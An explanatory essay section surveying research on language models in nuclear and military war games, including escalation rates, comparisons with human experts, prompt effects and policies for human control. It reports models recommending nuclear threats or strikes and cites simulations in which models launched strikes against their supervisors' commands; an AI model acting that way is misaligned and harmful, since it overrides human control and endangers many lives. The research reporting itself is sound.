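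The largest test so far found much less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers from CSIS and Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using them in under 2%. On average, they recommended threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that part of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies.

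The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks. In an average game of Payne's tournament, the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models played to win a continuing crisis, while the CSIS models answered single multiple-choice questions.

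The answers also varied when the same question was repeated, which an adviser who asks only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once.

### How the models compare with people

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised a US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same scenario separately, with 80 simulated games for each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

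All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. The strangest result was that GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect US troops, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so these models were poor substitutes for particular people.

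*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second. The models' choices became significantly more severe between rounds. The students' choices also became more severe, so the scenarios themselves may have encouraged some escalation.

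### What the games can't show

A few words in the instructions can change the results considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the eight-country game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. That conclusion seems too strong to rest on ten games per setting with one small model, and a user in a crisis could just as easily write instructions that encourage escalation.

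*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) comes close to showing this. In its game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and AI players who set their own goals found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. Other analysts attribute escalation to training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

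The language of the question may also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models did so far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

If a language model also decides what happens after each move, the whole game may reflect its assumptions. Matlin argues in *Position* (2026) that war games using language models should not inform policy or crisis response unless they have a safety argument that others can audit, and that such games are better used to expose a model's faults.

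No state is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. The games are therefore weak evidence of how often AI would start a war. They are better evidence of the advice a staff officer might get from AI, but they leave out the colleagues who would argue with that advice and the leaders who would reject it. The best test would be to give some teams of experienced officials an AI adviser and others none, then compare their decisions.

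### How AI might restrain a crisis

People escalate conflicts by mistake even without software. In August 1964, the United States bombed North Vietnam after US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack that almost certainly never happened. Software that compared the ships' confused radar and sonar reports might have raised doubts before the bombing. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI could help leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where they could contain it.

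Better information helps only if leaders have time to absorb it. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

A machine also can't panic in a crisis, but it can't be restrained by fear either. Payne points out that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools partly because they don't feel it. The war games with models don't show whether the benefit of avoiding panic outweighs the loss of that restraint.

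The evidence is stronger that states retaliate less forcefully for uncrewed losses. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in war games with security professionals and published the results in 2022. Players responded less forcefully when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

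Governments may also take more risks when each loss does them less harm. Suppose 100 crewed flights over disputed territory lead to two shootdowns, each with a 10% chance of starting a wider fight, for an expected 0.2 wider fights. If using drones cuts that chance to 3% but the government flies 500 missions with the same loss rate, it should expect ten shootdowns and 0.3 wider fights, so the total risk rises even though each shootdown is less likely to escalate.

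Another human war game, which the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, described in 2020, was less encouraging. People played several countries with advanced autonomous forces, and the speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. Because it was a single game, it shows that this can happen but not how often. In the Taiwan game, telling the experts that the new AI weapon was more or less accurate made no significant difference to their choices, but whether China seemed to want escalation did affect them. At least in that scenario, a more accurate weapon may not make leaders calmer or more reckless.

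### Keeping nuclear decisions human

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment, with no inspections to check compliance. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it. According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, has made some commitment of this kind.

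Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Taking part could mean approving each attack or only setting limits beforehand. Read strictly, the agreement would rule out weapons that the Pentagon's directive allows officials to approve.

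Human control over nuclear use can prevent a disaster when warning systems fail. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

The military disadvantage of refusing to automate nuclear launch is delay. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine much less, so an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they could order a response. The usual solution is to keep some nuclear weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, as Britain and France do with submarines. This gives leaders time to think, but it is expensive, and a poorer country may be tempted to automate launch instead. Refusing to automate may also weaken deterrence. Payne cites experiments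 by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less chance to hold back.

A promise of human control doesn't cover the advice leaders receive, and a president could make the final decision after reading only a model's summary. Asking the model the same question many times and showing leaders the full range of answers would take little time and would expose the instability that Jensen and colleagues found. The model should also have no connection to the launch system, because instructing it to obey is not enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisors' commands.

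### Limits on automatic replies

Armies could let software intercept incoming missiles but limit its counterattacks. For example, an army might let its software order three counterattacks before a commander must approve more. If each side strikes back 1.2 times as hard as it was last hit, the army's third counterattack will be about 2.5 times as strong as the enemy's first attack. The army then can't escalate further until a commander approves another counterattack.

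An enemy who knows the limit can exploit it. If the commander needs two hours to decide and the enemy attacks every 20 minutes, the army absorbs six attacks without hitting back. It can reduce that number by having a commander ready to decide sooner, but that commander will know less about what is happening.

An army could also bar its software from recommending attacks on nuclear forces and the radars that warn of a nuclear attack. That would make the rival's leaders less afraid of losing their deterrent, but the rival could then protect its conventional launchers by placing them near these forces and radars. If some launchers can fire both nuclear and conventional missiles, the army would also have to leave some very dangerous conventional weapons alone.

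### Crisis channels

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to create a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could let one side explain within minutes that an attack was an accident. The other side would still have to believe that explanation, which is easier if the attacks have stopped.

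Like an accident report, the explanation may reveal a military weakness, and an enemy could use the call to gain time for its next attack. Officials also have to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused.
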